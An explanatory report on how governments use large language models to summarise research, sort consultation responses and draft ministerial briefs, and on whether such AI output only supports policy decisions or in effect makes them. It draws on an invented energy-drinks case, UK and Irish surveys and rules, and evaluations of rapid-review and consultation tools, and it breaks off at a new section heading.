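# Governments' use of AI to summarise evidence and draft policy, and the line between supporting a decision and making it

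## How advice becomes a government decision, and where AI enters

Ministers and senior officials rely on other people's work to decide most policy questions. Civil servants read the research, consult the public and interested groups, work out what the government could do, and write a brief (often called a submission in Britain) that gives the minister the facts, the options and usually a recommendation. Civil servants in many countries now use artificial intelligence for parts of this work, mostly to summarise reports, sort consultation responses and draft text. Governments usually call this decision support and say that people still make the decisions.

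Decision support means giving information, analysis or options to a person who then decides. Decision making means choosing which option the government adopts, with the authority to do so. The two are easy to distinguish in principle, but it is harder to say whether they remain separate when an AI system has produced much of what the minister reads. The answer affects who should be held responsible for a bad policy.

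### The systems in use

Most of the tools are large language models (LLMs), AI systems trained on text that produce text in reply to an instruction. An LLM builds its answer from statistical patterns in its training text and does not look facts up in a checked source. According to Medaglia (2025), in *Better Policymaking in the Age of AI*, this is why LLMs tend to produce false statements. In one of Medaglia's examples, the European Parliament deployed a model to help citizens query its historical archives, and the model misidentified the first President of the European Commission.

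A common remedy is retrieval-augmented generation. Software first fetches passages from documents that the user has chosen, and the model then writes its answer from those passages. For example, an official can load a regulator's last five reports and ask questions about them. This reduces some errors, but the search can still miss the relevant passage, and the model can still misstate the passage it receives.

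A fabricated reference is a model-generated citation to a source that does not exist or does not contain what the text attributes to it. It usually looks like any other citation. *Policy making in the era of artificial intelligence*, a paper from the Institute for Government, a London think tank, makes the wider point that wrong answers from LLMs often sound plausible and that catching them takes knowledge of the subject.

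### One question on its way to a minister

Take an invented case. A health ministry has to settle whether shops may sell high-caffeine energy drinks to children under 16.

Somebody first has to define the problem, which could be children's sleep, obesity, behaviour in class, or shops that ignore a voluntary code. Each definition brings different facts and remedies. Defining the problem as obesity draws attention to sugar, which suggests a tax more readily than an age limit. This is called framing: the choice of what the problem is, which facts count and which options anyone considers. An official who asks an LLM to summarise the issue also gets a framing, even if they didn't want one.

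Officials then gather evidence, often through a rapid evidence review if they are under a deadline. This is a literature review with a shortened search and appraisal, and an AI system can search, screen and summarise for them. The ministry also consults by publishing a proposal and inviting responses, which software can group into themes. In answer to *AQW 44969/22-27*, a written Assembly question (McGlone, 2026), Northern Ireland's agriculture minister said the department used AI to summarise reports, prepare material for workshops and support initial analysis of consultation data. The minister added that nobody had used it to "directly draft" legislation or policy.

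Next, officials list the options. For energy drinks, these might be an age limit, a tax, a tighter voluntary code, or no change. A model can produce this list in seconds, though the Institute for Government warns in its paper that LLMs tend towards standard answers and seldom offer a radical one unless the user pushes for it. Officials then condense everything into a few pages and make a recommendation. Northern Ireland's First Minister and deputy First Minister told McGlone (2026), in *AQW 44967/22-27*, that their department had used AI to draft and refine briefing materials and to assist with research.

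The think tank worries most about this stage. Evidence rarely points one way, so a recommendation always puts some considerations above others. If a model writes the first draft, it may rank children's health above parents' freedom, or shopkeepers' costs above both, without stating the ranking. An official who doesn't look for it can give the minister a recommendation based on assumptions the minister rejects.

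The minister reads the brief, may ask questions, and decides. Ministers can now put those questions to an LLM as well as to officials. The Institute for Government says this could help ministers challenge their officials better, or could leave them attached to superficial talking points. Officials then record the reasons for the decision for parliament, the public and any court that later reviews it, and an LLM can draft that text too.

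Real policy work is less orderly than the invented case. Medaglia uses a standard four-stage cycle (setting the agenda, formulating policy, implementing it and evaluating it) but stresses that the stages overlap, run in parallel and repeat. A consultation response about caffeine tablets might send the health officials back to the evidence, or even to the definition of the problem. Still, five of the seven stages in the invented case come before the minister chooses, and they contain nearly all the reading and writing. By the time the minister receives the brief, officials have set aside most of the possible problems, many of the studies and some of the options.

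### Where the idea of decision support comes from

The American social scientist Herbert Simon gave the standard account of these stages in 1960. He called the search for conditions that require a decision "intelligence", borrowing the military sense of the word. "Design" meant inventing, developing and analysing possible courses of action, and "choice" meant selecting one. In the energy-drinks case, defining the problem and gathering evidence are intelligence, listing and comparing options is design, and the minister's signature is choice.

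Gorry and Scott Morton (1971), in *A Framework for Management Information Systems*, quote Simon's warning that each of the three phases of decision-making (intelligence, design and choice) is itself a complex decision process containing all three. People who cite the phases often omit this warning. Screening studies belongs to the intelligence phase, but whoever does it must choose whether to include each study. If an AI system does the screening, its output determines which studies the advisers read, long before anyone discusses a decision.

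Gorry and Scott Morton, both at MIT, argued that fifteen years of business computing had barely changed how managers decide because firms had computerised routine work and left the important decisions alone. They sorted decisions by how far people could write rules for each phase. Reordering stock is fully structured. When stock falls below a set level, a formula gives the quantity and the system places the order without a manager. Buying another company is unstructured, so the manager has to supply judgement, evaluation and "insights into problem definition". In mixed cases, they divided the work between manager and computer by phase. When a problem was hard to find but easy to solve, they suggested that people and machine share the search and that the manager "leave the design and choice to the computer".

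So they drew the line between what people could reduce to a rule and what they could not, and did not reserve choice for people. They also expected the line to move as managers came to understand more of their decisions well enough to hand them over. They called tools for unstructured decisions "management decision systems". The name "decision support systems" was in use by the end of the decade, when Scott Morton's *Decision Support Systems* (1979) presented such systems as emerging tools for planning.

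Governments' use of LLMs nearly reverses this arrangement. The person still makes the choice, but the machine does part of the work of finding the problem and listing the options, which Gorry and Scott Morton left to the manager in unstructured cases. Nobody has since written down rules for defining a policy problem, but an LLM produces a fluent definition without them. The term "decision support" is still used, but in 1971 it would have implied that somebody had first modelled the decision and worked out which parts a system could handle, a step Gorry and Scott Morton thought essential.

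### Three tests for who decided

Suppose an LLM wrote the whole energy-drinks brief. The brief recommends an age limit, an official forwards it, and the minister signs. There are at least three ways to draw the line between supporting a decision and making it, and they give different answers about who made this one. The names used for them here are working labels, not legal terms.

Under the formal test, the decision-maker is whoever signs or holds the legal power. That is the minister, so the model only supported the decision. Anyone can check this, and it leaves a person who must answer for the policy. The test's weakness is that nothing about the brief can change the result. The minister counts as the decision-maker whether they spent a week arguing over the options or signed in a hurry.

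Under the causal test, an AI's output made the difference to a decision if a different output would have changed the outcome. Suppose a minister approves an age limit after reading an AI-drafted brief that recommends one. If the same minister would have approved a voluntary code had the brief recommended that instead, the output made the difference. The effect can also be a matter of degree. In an invented example with only these two options, the minister follows the recommendation nine times in ten, whichever it is. Switching the recommendation from the age limit to the code then lowers the chance of an age limit from 90% to 10%, an effect of 80 percentage points. There might be no effect on a minister who had promised an age limit at the last election. The file on a single decision rarely shows how much the recommendation mattered, because the minister never saw the alternative brief.

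The causal test proves too much if it treats influence as authority, since human advisers also change outcomes. The Northcote-Trevelyan Report of 1854, in effect the founding document of the British civil service, expected permanent officials to "advise, assist, and, to some extent, influence" ministers, and nobody concluded that the officials were the government. Influence without authority may still be harmful, however. A minister can ask a human adviser why the age limit came out on top, but an official who forwards a model's draft may not know the reason.

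Under the reasons test, a minister made the decision if they weighed the considerations and can give reasons of their own. Say the minister asked why the limit should be 16 and not 18, thought about the cost to small shops, and can explain why the benefit is worth it. That minister passes the test even though a model wrote every word of the brief, while a minister who can only repeat the summary paragraph fails. The test is hard to apply because a brief supplies reasons as well as a recommendation, so a minister who gives good reasons may just be repeating the brief. Ministers also can't weigh an option that the brief left out.

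The hardest case is a careful minister who reads everything and finds the argument for an age limit convincing, but would have found the opposite brief just as convincing. The minister made the decision according to the formal and reasons tests, but the model's output settled it according to the causal test. Making a decision requires both settling the option and having the authority to do so. An AI system has no authority, so it cannot make the decision in the full sense, but the minister who has that authority may have settled very little.

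### How common the use is

*People Survey 2025* (Dunton, 2026) reports that the British government's annual survey of civil servants asked about AI for the first time in autumn 2025. Across 102 organisations, 343,961 people answered, a response rate of 59%, and 27% said they save an hour or more a week by using AI tools.

The *Civil Service People Survey 2025* (2026) defines that figure as the median of the organisations' scores, so large departments count no more than small agencies. Dunton described it as the share of respondents. Two of the largest departments, the tax authority HMRC and the Department for Work and Pensions, both scored 22%. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology scored 57%, and Dunton put the Treasury at 50% or more. The Scottish Courts and Tribunals Service was lowest, at 6.5%.

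The answers are staff's own estimates of the time they saved, and they miss anyone who uses AI but saves less than an hour. The survey's only other question on AI was whether it was likely to change how staff do their job within five years, and 76% thought it was (again the middle organisation's score). Neither question covered what people use the tools for. The Treasury and the science department both do a lot of policy work, so their high scores would fit heavy use of AI in that work, but the survey can't confirm this.

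Japan's figures are higher. Jiji Press' *Generative AI Reduces Working Hours for Japan Govt Staff* reports that the country's Digital Agency surveyed ministry and agency staff in August and September 2026 about Gennai, the government's own AI platform. The 6,439 people who gave valid answers reported saving an average of 110 minutes a week. Just over half reported saving at least an hour, while 34.6% saw little change. Many said Gennai helped them produce a rough draft quickly or find information in large volumes of documents, tasks that belong to the drafting and evidence stages of policy work.

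Civil servants' attitudes to AI are less settled than the time savings suggest. *Back civil servants to 'rewire Whitehall', report urges*, from the FDA, a British civil service union, describes a survey of 2,067 civil servants for the union's report with the Fabian Society, a think tank. In the survey, 72% had introduced AI to improve their team's work or wanted to, but the figure does not separate the two groups. While 79% were at least slightly concerned about AI's use in their organisation, only 3% gave an example of something that had gone wrong.

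Ministers have described how officials use AI, but not how often. Hilary Benn, the Northern Ireland Secretary, said in April 2026 that officials who draft legislation most commonly use AI to check and critique drafts, according to Parallel Parliament's *Northern Ireland Office* (2026). A science minister said the same month that approved tools supported officials "across the breadth of their work", according to Parallel Parliament's *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology* (2026). Northern Ireland's infrastructure minister told McGlone (2026), in *AQW 45093/22-27*, that the department holds no information on individual use. All its staff have Microsoft's Copilot Chat, and 109 have a more advanced licence. Everyone there also uses search engines with built-in AI features, so an official can read an AI summary without opening an AI tool.

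### Ireland's departmental rules

In January 2025, fourteen Irish government departments ruled out using AI to design or formulate legislation, according to The Irish Times' *Government departments and agencies take mixed approach to AI, survey finds* (2025). The department for further and higher education said its officials did not use AI to generate official text, in a written answer published by the Irish parliament (Oireachtas, 2025). By April 2026 the same department was using AI for textual work, summarising and structuring workshops, with a person reviewing all text. That month The Irish Times reported on ministers' replies to questions from Ged Nash, a Labour member of parliament. It found that departments generally did not allow staff to have AI write official documents, though some let them use it to help with drafting. Other rules varied between departments.

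| Department | What staff may do with AI | What the department rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Enterprise | Research, first drafts, layouts, supporting decision making | Leaving value judgements to the tool |
| Transport | First drafts of some official documents | Drafting replies to parliamentary questions or public representations |
| Public Expenditure | Initial background research | Generated material in memoranda for Government, speeches or parliamentary replies |
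| Finance | Use "as an aid" | Generating memos for Government, speeches or parliamentary replies |
| Children | Drafting with approved tools under human oversight | Undisclosed AI-generated content |
| Health | Official work with an approved business case | Directly creating official documents |
| Agriculture | No permitted use mentioned | Policy documents, speeches, parliamentary replies, press releases |

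Darragh O'Brien headed two departments with different positions on using AI. Transport let staff produce some first drafts with it, while Climate, Energy and the Environment said it did not currently use AI.

Most of these rules set out who may write the finished document, who must check it and who answers for it, which suits the formal test. Enterprise's rules come closest to the reasons test, because they require staff to make their own value judgements and remain "100 per cent responsible for all outputs". The rules are of little use for the causal test. In Public Expenditure, an official may use AI for the background research on energy drinks and then write every word of the memorandum by hand. This follows the rule, but the model may still have determined which studies the memorandum relies on.

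The restrictions on final text were still in place by the summer, when departments said that staff could use certain tools but not to generate answers to parliamentary questions, as the Irish Examiner's *Government departments deny using AI to answer questions from TDs* reported. In November the Department of Public Expenditure drew up a paper for a new Cabinet subcommittee on AI. Its main findings, according to The Irish Times' *AI should be catalyst to rethink how Government operates, Ministers told* (2026), were that adoption across the public service is uneven and that staff use AI mainly for drafting, summarising and processing documents. The public service is much wider than the departments that answered Nash, so the paper doesn't show that anyone broke a rule. Public Expenditure officials asked ministers to replace "dispersed adoption" with a co-ordinated national capability, so that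 one part of government can reuse what has worked in another.

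## Summarising research evidence

Suppose the health ministry has identified children's health as the problem and now wants research evidence on energy drinks. A rigorous evidence review can take up to 1,000 hours, according to Nesta, a British research and innovation foundation. When a minister is waiting, officials usually ask for a rapid review instead, and several British departments have tried using AI to make rapid reviews even faster.

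A rapid review goes through much the same steps as any other. Researchers set the question, search for studies, screen out the irrelevant ones, extract the facts from the rest, judge how far to trust each study, and combine the results into an overall answer. There are AI tools for every step. Each step, like each of Simon's three phases, involves choices of its own.

### Question and search

A review question has to be narrow enough to search on. "Are energy drinks bad for children?" is too broad, so an official might ask an LLM to sharpen it and get back "Does regular use of high-caffeine drinks reduce sleep in under-16s?" The new question leaves out behaviour in class, so the review will contain no studies of it. An official could miss this because the new question looks like a tidier version of the original, but it is quick to check because there is only one sentence to read.

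A conventional database search matches words. Anyone who types the same terms into the same database gets the same list and can report how they got it. Thomas explains in *Critiquing and evaluating this new generation of LLM-based evidence synthesis tools* that newer tools also store each paper as a string of numbers that represents its meaning. A search for energy drinks can then find a paper on "caffeinated beverages" that never mentions energy drinks. But users often can't tell where the tool looked or how much it missed. RAISE is guidance on AI written by specialists in evidence reviews. According to a summary of it by the software vendor Nested Knowledge, *Responsible use of AI in evidence Synthesis*, some AI searches returned fewer than half of the studies that a traditional search found.

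The order in which a tool lists papers also matters, since people under a deadline read from the top. In *Exploring the utility of artificial intelligence (AI) research tools*, Avis, Ball and colleagues (2026) found that one tool favoured well-cited papers, typically by academics in the Global North. This bias might do little harm to a review of energy drinks in Britain, but it could badly skew one on farming in Malawi.

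Invented papers used to be the most obvious failure in AI literature reviews. Avis and colleagues recount that Haman and Školník tried ChatGPT for a literature review in 2023, found that two-thirds of the papers it listed did not exist, and advised against using it in research. Two years later they repeated the test with ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, got real and influential papers, and reversed their advice. However, a list of real papers can still leave out an important one, and readers cannot tell from the list alone that it is missing.

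### Screening, recall and precision

Say the search for energy drinks returns 2,000 records, of which 40 are relevant. (These numbers are invented.) Somebody now has to go through the titles and abstracts and decide which papers to keep. Two measures describe how well a tool does this. Recall, or sensitivity, is the share of the relevant records that the tool keeps. Precision is the share of the kept records that are relevant. If the tool keeps 300 records and 36 of them are relevant, then:

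- recall = 36 ÷ 40 = 90%
- precision = 36 ÷ 300 = 12%

Officials now read 300 records instead of 2,000, but the review has lost four relevant papers. A stricter instruction might make the tool keep only 60 records, 30 of them relevant. Precision would rise to 50%, but recall would fall to 75%, with ten relevant papers lost. Reviewers generally care more about recall, because they can discard an irrelevant record in a minute, but the review leaves out the findings of any paper it loses.

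Overall accuracy is a poor guide here. A tool that rejected all 2,000 records would classify 1,960 of them correctly, which is 98% accuracy, but it would miss all 40 relevant records.

Recall is also hard to measure, because nobody knows there are 40 relevant papers until someone has read all the records. A small spot check is likely to miss the lost papers. If an official draws 100 of the 1,700 rejected records at random, there is about a 78% chance that none of the four lost papers will be among them.

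Published results vary a lot. *Artificial intelligence-driven study selection in systematic reviews of randomized controlled trials* tested three LLMs on five medical and health-economic reviews, each with 485 to 3,966 records and 20 to 70 eligible studies. Llama 3.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash reached recall of 90% or more on titles and abstracts and cut the reading by 62% to 97%. Qwen 2.5 cut the reading further, but its recall was between 77% and 89%.

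*Prompt engineering of large language models for paper screening in medical meta-analyses* reports weaker results from 515 prompts, with average recall of 83.6% and precision of 18.5%. The prompts that best balanced the two would have saved more than eight weeks of work, but with recall of 72.2% they would have missed over a quarter of the relevant papers. Part of the gap between the studies probably comes from the prompts, since the first team kept refining its prompts to protect recall while the second averaged over good and bad ones. An official who uses a single untested prompt is closer to the second case. Both studies used models that are now well behind the best available.

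### Extraction, appraisal and synthesis

Extraction means pulling the same facts from every study, such as the country, sample, method and result. LLMs are good at this when the fact is easy to find. In a trial by the Behavioural Insights Team, a British research organisation that began as a government unit, Claude's output wrongly stated that a study did not cover the UK. Egan, Leak-Smith and colleagues (2025) opened the paper and found the UK mentioned only in a footnote (*AI-Assisted vs human-only evidence review*).

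Appraisal means judging how far to believe a study. A survey that finds tired teenagers drink more caffeine can't show whether the caffeine kept them awake or they drank it because they were already tired. Human appraisers often disagree on such judgements, so there is little agreed material for testing an AI tool. Nested Knowledge describes the risk of invented content at this step as high.

The appraisal also depends on which text the tool reads. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) found that, in some fields, an LLM interpreted a paper's main result as stronger when it worked from the abstract than when it worked from the discussion, where authors tend to put their doubts. The study covered one model and a few journals from one publisher. Abstracts may also be getting more confident. *SciZoom* (2026) compared machine-learning abstracts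 from before and after LLMs came into use and found that hedging words such as "may" and "suggest" had become 22.8% less frequent. This is consistent with the idea that LLMs remove caution when researchers write with them, but the comparison can't prove it and covers only one area of research.

A review answers its question through synthesis. A slide in Thomas and Hair's *Introducing Responsible AI use in evidence SynthEsis (RAISE)* reads "Summarisation is not synthesis". A summary of 20 studies reports what each one found. To synthesise them, somebody has to work out whether they can be combined (a trial on adults and a survey of 13-year-olds may not belong together) and whether the answer would still hold without the weakest ones. An LLM can write a confident paragraph about the overall finding even if nobody has done this work.

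### Overgeneralisation

A summary overgeneralises when it drops the limits of a finding. For example, a study of 14-year-olds in two towns might find that those who drank a can of energy drink a day reported sleeping 20 minutes less. The summary "Energy drinks harm children's sleep" leaves out the age, the place, the amount and the reliance on children's own reports. It also presents an association as a cause. *Generics in science communication* (Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues, 2025) calls such unquantified statements generics and gives the example "statins reduce cardiovascular events". The reader can't tell whether that means all patients, most or some.

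*Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries from ten LLMs with the original texts to measure how often the models overgeneralised. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B did so in 26% to 73% of cases, and newer models tended to do worse than older ones. Models were about twice as likely to overgeneralise when asked for accuracy as when simply asked for a summary, according to Live Science's *AI chatbots oversimplify scientific studies and gloss over critical details*.

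In a direct comparison with summaries by people, the models had 4.85 times the odds of producing a broad generalisation. Live Science and the paper's abstract describe this as roughly five times more likely, which can mislead because odds are not probabilities. If 20% of the human summaries generalised broadly, an odds ratio of 4.85 would mean about 55% of the models' summaries did, less than three times as many. The comparison was also uneven. Experts had written the human summaries, according to PsyPost's *AI chatbots often misrepresent scientific studies and newer models may be worse*, but the researchers had not told the models to write for experts, according to Scimex's *AI summaries of scientific research oversimplify findings*. Most of the material was medical.

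Still, the effect is large and has plausible explanations. In Utrecht University's *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings*, Chin-Yee suggests that models overgeneralise because they learn from scientific writing, which often contains overgeneralisations. The people who rate answers during training may also prefer ones that sound helpful and widely applicable.

In a follow-up study, *Generics in science communication*, Peters and colleagues asked laypeople, scientists and LLMs to rate scientific conclusions. The LLMs gave higher ratings than either group of people. ChatGPT-5 also preferred generics for reporting science, while the human respondents clearly disliked them. This suggests that the tendency to overgeneralise persists in a newer model, though the researchers didn't measure how often that model overgeneralises in a summary.

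For the energy-drinks review, the study limitations that summaries omit are often the ones that matter to policy. A minister choosing between an age limit of 16 or 18 needs to know that a study covered only 14-year-olds.

### The Behavioural Insights Team comparison

Egan and colleagues had two junior researchers carry out the same rapid review between January and March 2024, one with AI and one without. The review was for two government departments and covered how the spread of new technology affects growth and productivity in the UK. The researchers had similar experience, worked separately, and started from the same briefing, search terms and criteria for including studies. The one with AI used Elicit and Consensus to find papers, Claude 2 to screen and summarise them, and Claude 2 and ChatGPT 4 to help write the report.

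| Phase | Hours without AI | Hours with AI | Change with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanning (search) | 23 | 16 | −30% |
| Selection (screening) | 10 | 14 | +40% |
| Analysis | 34 | 15 | −56% |
| Synthesis | 32.5 | 18.5 | −43% |
| Revisions | 18.25 | 27 | +48% |
| Total | 117.75 | 90.5 | −23% |

The AI-assisted review took 63.5 hours to reach a first draft, 36 fewer than the 99.5 hours taken without AI. The departments judged the AI-assisted draft to be the weaker one, and the extra revisions took 8.75 hours, about a quarter of the time saved. Selection was slower with AI because the researcher working without it had already got to know the papers while searching. The AI-assisted scanning time includes four hours spent choosing tools, which an experienced user wouldn't need.

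One reviewer compared the AI-assisted text to an "undergrad essay". It treated the studies one by one and made few connections between them. But the reviewers knew which text was AI-assisted, and several said they felt more suspicious of it. Some of the extra revision may reflect that suspicion.

Egan and colleagues rated the finished reviews as similar in quality, but the reviews drew on very different evidence. Sixteen references appeared only in the human review, 18 only in the AI-assisted one, and four in both. Half of the AI-assisted review's references focused on the UK, compared with a fifth of the human review's. The AI-assisted review also cited eight studies from 2000 to 2009, while the human review cited one.

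The findings matched better. Each review listed six ways in which technology affects growth, and Egan and colleagues judged four of them similar in theme, but some of these matches are loose. Under "cost barriers", the human review found that large firms can better absorb the high cost of new technology, while the AI-assisted review found that new technology can lower costs, particularly for small firms. A minister considering subsidies for small firms could draw opposite lessons from the two findings. Two of the three conclusions also matched. The third was about the market for services between businesses in the human review, and about manufacturers adopting robots in the AI-assisted one.

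With only one review on each side, the trial can't separate the effect of the tools from the effect of the researcher. If the person with AI would have finished in 90 hours without it, the tools saved no time. If they would have needed 130, the tools saved more than the table shows. Separating the two effects would take many researchers on each side, or the same researchers working with and without AI on different topics. Egan and colleagues call their trial "effectively a case-study" and say that the results don't generalise.

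The same problem affects the references. The small overlap shows that two credible reviews of one question can give a minister almost entirely different evidence, but it doesn't show that AI caused the difference, because there was no second human review to compare with the first. Two human reviewers might also have chosen mostly different papers. If they had picked 20 and 22 papers at random from 110 equally suitable ones, they would have shared four on average (20 × 22 ÷ 110). Researchers don't pick at random, but the topic was broad enough for a pool of that size. The tools probably contributed to the difference, since the same search in Google Scholar and Elicit produced no paper in common on the first page. We can't tell from this evidence which list was better.

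Egan and colleagues also gave ChatGPT 4 a 350-word briefing and asked it to go straight to conclusions. They found the result sensible but too general to act on. These models are now several generations old, so the trial is best read as evidence of what AI could do in early 2024.

### Trials since then

Avis and colleagues ran their pilot from October 2024 to April 2025 at K4DD, a research programme that answers questions from the UK Foreign Office. Its rapid reviews usually involve six days of desk research. Ten researchers tried three types of tool (a chatbot, a research assistant and systematic-review software) on 19 pieces of work, 15 of them rapid reviews. They rated the tools ideal for four, tolerable for one, superficial for 11 and of no use for three. On speed, 44% of their comments were positive and 6% negative. On quality, 22% were positive and 28% negative, and the rest were mixed.

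K4DD's result sounds more pessimistic than the Behavioural Insights Team's, but the two trials tested different things. K4DD told its researchers not to generate review text with AI and banned them from uploading documents. In the Behavioural Insights Team's earlier trial, analysis and synthesis accounted for 33 of the 36 hours saved before revisions, and both relied on uploading material or drafting text. K4DD therefore left out most of the work on which AI had saved time. It also collected opinions and did not compare hours with and without the tools.

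The Department for Business and Trade (DBT) has built its own prototype, which it describes in *Transforming Rapid Evidence Assessments with Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The user enters a research question, and the tool suggests themes, proposes a structure for the review, searches large research databases such as OpenAlex and returns a table of recommended papers. It discards any record without an abstract, which may exclude some government and charity reports. In a review on energy drinks, it could miss an evaluation of the voluntary code. The tool also proposes the structure before anyone has read a paper, so the structure can shape what the analyst looks for.

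One tester said that the prototype provides "a solid evidence base within minutes". DBT's announcement includes only comments like this, which show that analysts like the tool. It gives no figures for recall or precision, so readers can't tell whether the tool finds the right papers.

A test of Elicit by health research units in England is better designed to answer that. According to the NIHR Policy Research Unit in Healthy Ageing's *How can AI support responsive and rapid research scoping and evidence synthesis* (2025), the researchers first tried the tool on real policy questions, checked the accuracy of its summaries and asked policy teams how useful they were. They then used it to repeat a 2025 study on promoting physical activity among older, disadvantaged people, so that they could compare the two. The unit's project page gives no results, but the evaluation was on the programme of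 the unit's June webinar, *Can AI Deliver for Policy Research?* (2026).

### RAISE and the problem of "good enough"

More than 30 people from review organisations around the world wrote RAISE (Responsible AI use in Evidence Synthesis). They posted a first version in September 2024 and a second, in three papers, in summer 2025. They had updated the second version twice by April 2026, when Thomas and Hair gave their talk, hosted by the US National Academies. Nested Knowledge dates the edition it summarises to the same month.

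Four large review organisations, including the health specialist Cochrane, have adopted a common position in *Position statement on artificial intelligence (AI) use in evidence synthesis* (2025). Under it, review authors remain responsible for the whole review and must justify and report their use of AI. Thomas and Hair, and Nested Knowledge, explain that the detailed advice depends on the step of the review.

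| Step | RAISE's advice on AI |
|---|---|
| Question | A person checks the output |
| Search | Use it for scoping, or to add to a conventional search |
| Screening | Test the tool within the review |
| Extraction | Test the tool within the review and check its output |
| Appraisal | Test the tool within the review and keep human appraisal |
| Synthesis | Do not use an LLM to combine results across studies |

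Flemyng, who heads research integrity at Cochrane, says in *Right tool, right job* that the advice for every LLM-based tool is to "proceed with mitigations". That means either checking the output or testing the tool on part of the review before relying on it for the rest. Flemyng says that nobody has yet agreed how well a tool must perform.

Cochrane had to choose its own thresholds for CESAR, a study testing AI tools on about 15 updates of Cochrane reviews. It will drop a screening tool if measured recall is below 80%, or if the upper end of the confidence interval is below 95%. It will drop an extraction tool that makes major errors in more than 3% of cases. The balanced prompts with 72.2% recall would fail the screening test, while the best models in the five-review study might pass. Nested Knowledge, whose software is one of the two tools in CESAR, expected interim analyses in mid-2026.

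Testing a tool within a rapid review is hard. *Responsible Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Rapid Reviews*, by a Cochrane methods group, warns that pressure for speed makes AI especially appealing and potentially risky, and calls for robust validation. For the energy-drinks search, officials could screen 500 of the 2,000 records by hand and compare their choices with the tool's. That sample would contain about ten relevant papers. If the tool found nine of them, its true recall could be from about 55% to nearly 100%, so officials would have read a quarter of the records without learning whether the tool meets even the 80% threshold. They could instead use the tool only to add papers to a conventional search, which takes extra time but can't lose any papers that search would find.

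## Sorting and summarising consultation responses

Once the health ministry has its evidence, it publishes the proposed age limit and invites comments. Suppose 2,000 people and organisations respond. Analysts would normally read some of the responses to list the themes, then read all of them and record which themes each one raises. According to *Consult Evaluation* (Makinson, Lowe and colleagues, 2025), the British government runs about 600 consultations a year, some of which receive more than 100,000 responses. The Civic Tech Field Guide, a directory of public-interest software, repeats an official estimate that about 25 analysts need three months to process 30,000 responses.

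### How Consult works

LOTI's *Consultation thematic analysis using large language models* describes the problems a London local-government innovation team had when it pasted consultation responses into a chatbot. Large consultations didn't fit into one query, the themes changed from query to query, and the analysis left out some responses. Purpose-built tools instead give the model a series of small tasks in a fixed order.

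The British government's tool is Consult, built by the Incubator for AI, a team in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). ThemeFinder, a free software package, runs the model. The steps below come from DSIT's official record, *Consult*, and the evaluation by Makinson and colleagues.

1. The model adds background to the consultation question so that it makes sense on its own.
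2. It classifies each response as agreeing or disagreeing with the proposal.
3. It lists the themes in each batch of responses.
4. It merges similar themes into a shorter list.
5. It rewords the themes neutrally, so "age limits insult parents" might become "parental choice".
6. Officials edit the list by merging, splitting, adding or renaming themes.
7. The model assigns each response to any themes that fit.
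8. Software counts the themes and shows the totals on a dashboard, where officials can open the original responses.

Officials then write the consultation report. They have to read the counts carefully, because a neutral theme such as "parental choice" can include people on both sides.

DSIT's record, published in May 2025, states that the tool "makes no decisions", which is correct under the formal test. But Makinson and colleagues call the ranking of themes "the key driver of policy recommendations". If they are right, a different ranking could lead to a different policy, which is what matters under the causal test. In its documentation for the *ThemeFinder* package, the Incubator for AI advises against using the package for critical work yet.

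### The F1 score

The evaluations of Consult use the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, to measure the tool's agreement with human reviewers. Suppose a parent writes, "My son can't sleep after these drinks, and the shop by his school sells them to anyone." A reviewer assigns two themes, sleep and sales near schools, but the tool assigns only sleep.

- precision = 1 ÷ 1 = 100%, since the tool's only theme is correct
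- recall = 1 ÷ 2 = 50%, since the tool found one of the two themes
- F1 = 2 × (1 × 0.5) ÷ (1 + 0.5) = 0.67

The score runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if precision and recall are both high. The evaluators calculate it for each response and take the average.

### Agreement with reviewers

The first live evaluation used a Scottish consultation on non-surgical cosmetic procedures. The consultation drew responses from 2,075 individuals and 132 organisations, according to the Scottish Government's *Regulation and licensing of non-surgical cosmetic procedures*. Six officials divided up the answers to six questions and corrected the themes that Consult had assigned. Within months, a larger evaluation followed, using a Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) consultation about disability benefits. The Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025) reports the results. The DWP figures in the table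 cover 70,738 responses, each checked by one reviewer.

| | Scottish Government | DWP |
|---|---|---|
| Average F1, Consult against a reviewer | 0.76 | 0.816 |
| Responses that reviewers left unchanged | 60% | 73% |
| Themes that reviewers added | 1,671 | 19,047 |
| Themes that reviewers removed | 763 | 6,498 |
| Responses that reviewers marked as outside the theme list | 14% | 4.5% |
| Median time to check a response | 23 seconds | 19 seconds |

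People also disagree with each other about themes. For another 17,000 DWP responses, two reviewers chose identical themes 65% of the time, with an F1 of 0.710. The Incubator for AI concluded that Consult agrees with reviewers more than the reviewers agree with each other. It also found that Consult did equally well on responses from people with and without disabilities.

The comparison with human agreement is weaker than it looks, because the reviewers were editing Consult's answers. Suppose Consult assigns theme A, one reviewer adds B, and another adds C. Each reviewer's answer has an F1 of 0.67 against Consult's but only 0.5 against the other reviewer's. Consult scores higher even though both reviewers thought it had missed a theme. Policy experts also gave feedback on the themes between the two stages, so the two scores may not refer to the same list.

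The results for responses sent through a campaign website suggest that scores depend heavily on the set-up. Consult scored 0.46 and 0.42 against two reviewers, who scored 0.48 against each other. At the next stage, when a single reviewer checked each response, Consult's score rose to 0.86. The Incubator for AI calls these results encouraging but doesn't explain the increase.

A fairer test would have reviewers choose themes without seeing the tool's answer. An early DSIT test came closer. Two policy advisers labelled 200 responses to each of three questions, and a senior adviser supplied the reference answers. Consult matched the senior adviser's themes 62% of the time, compared with 70% to 73% for the two advisers.

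### Time saved

In the early test, Consult did in three minutes work that took people six hours. MHCLG Digital's *Using AI to support faster local plan consultation analysis* (2026) reports that PlanAI, a planning tool, cut the time needed to analyse responses from about 18.5 hours to 16 minutes in its first trial.

The saving for a whole consultation is probably much smaller, because officials still have to agree the themes, check the results and write the report. According to the Incubator for AI, DSIT used ThemeFinder on 800 responses about digital inclusion and found the main themes faster, but staff still had to read every response to write the full report. The Scottish evaluation has no figure for time saved, because nobody timed a manual analysis. The officials felt Consult had saved them a lot of time, although agreeing the list of themes took longer than they expected.

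### One objection among 2,000

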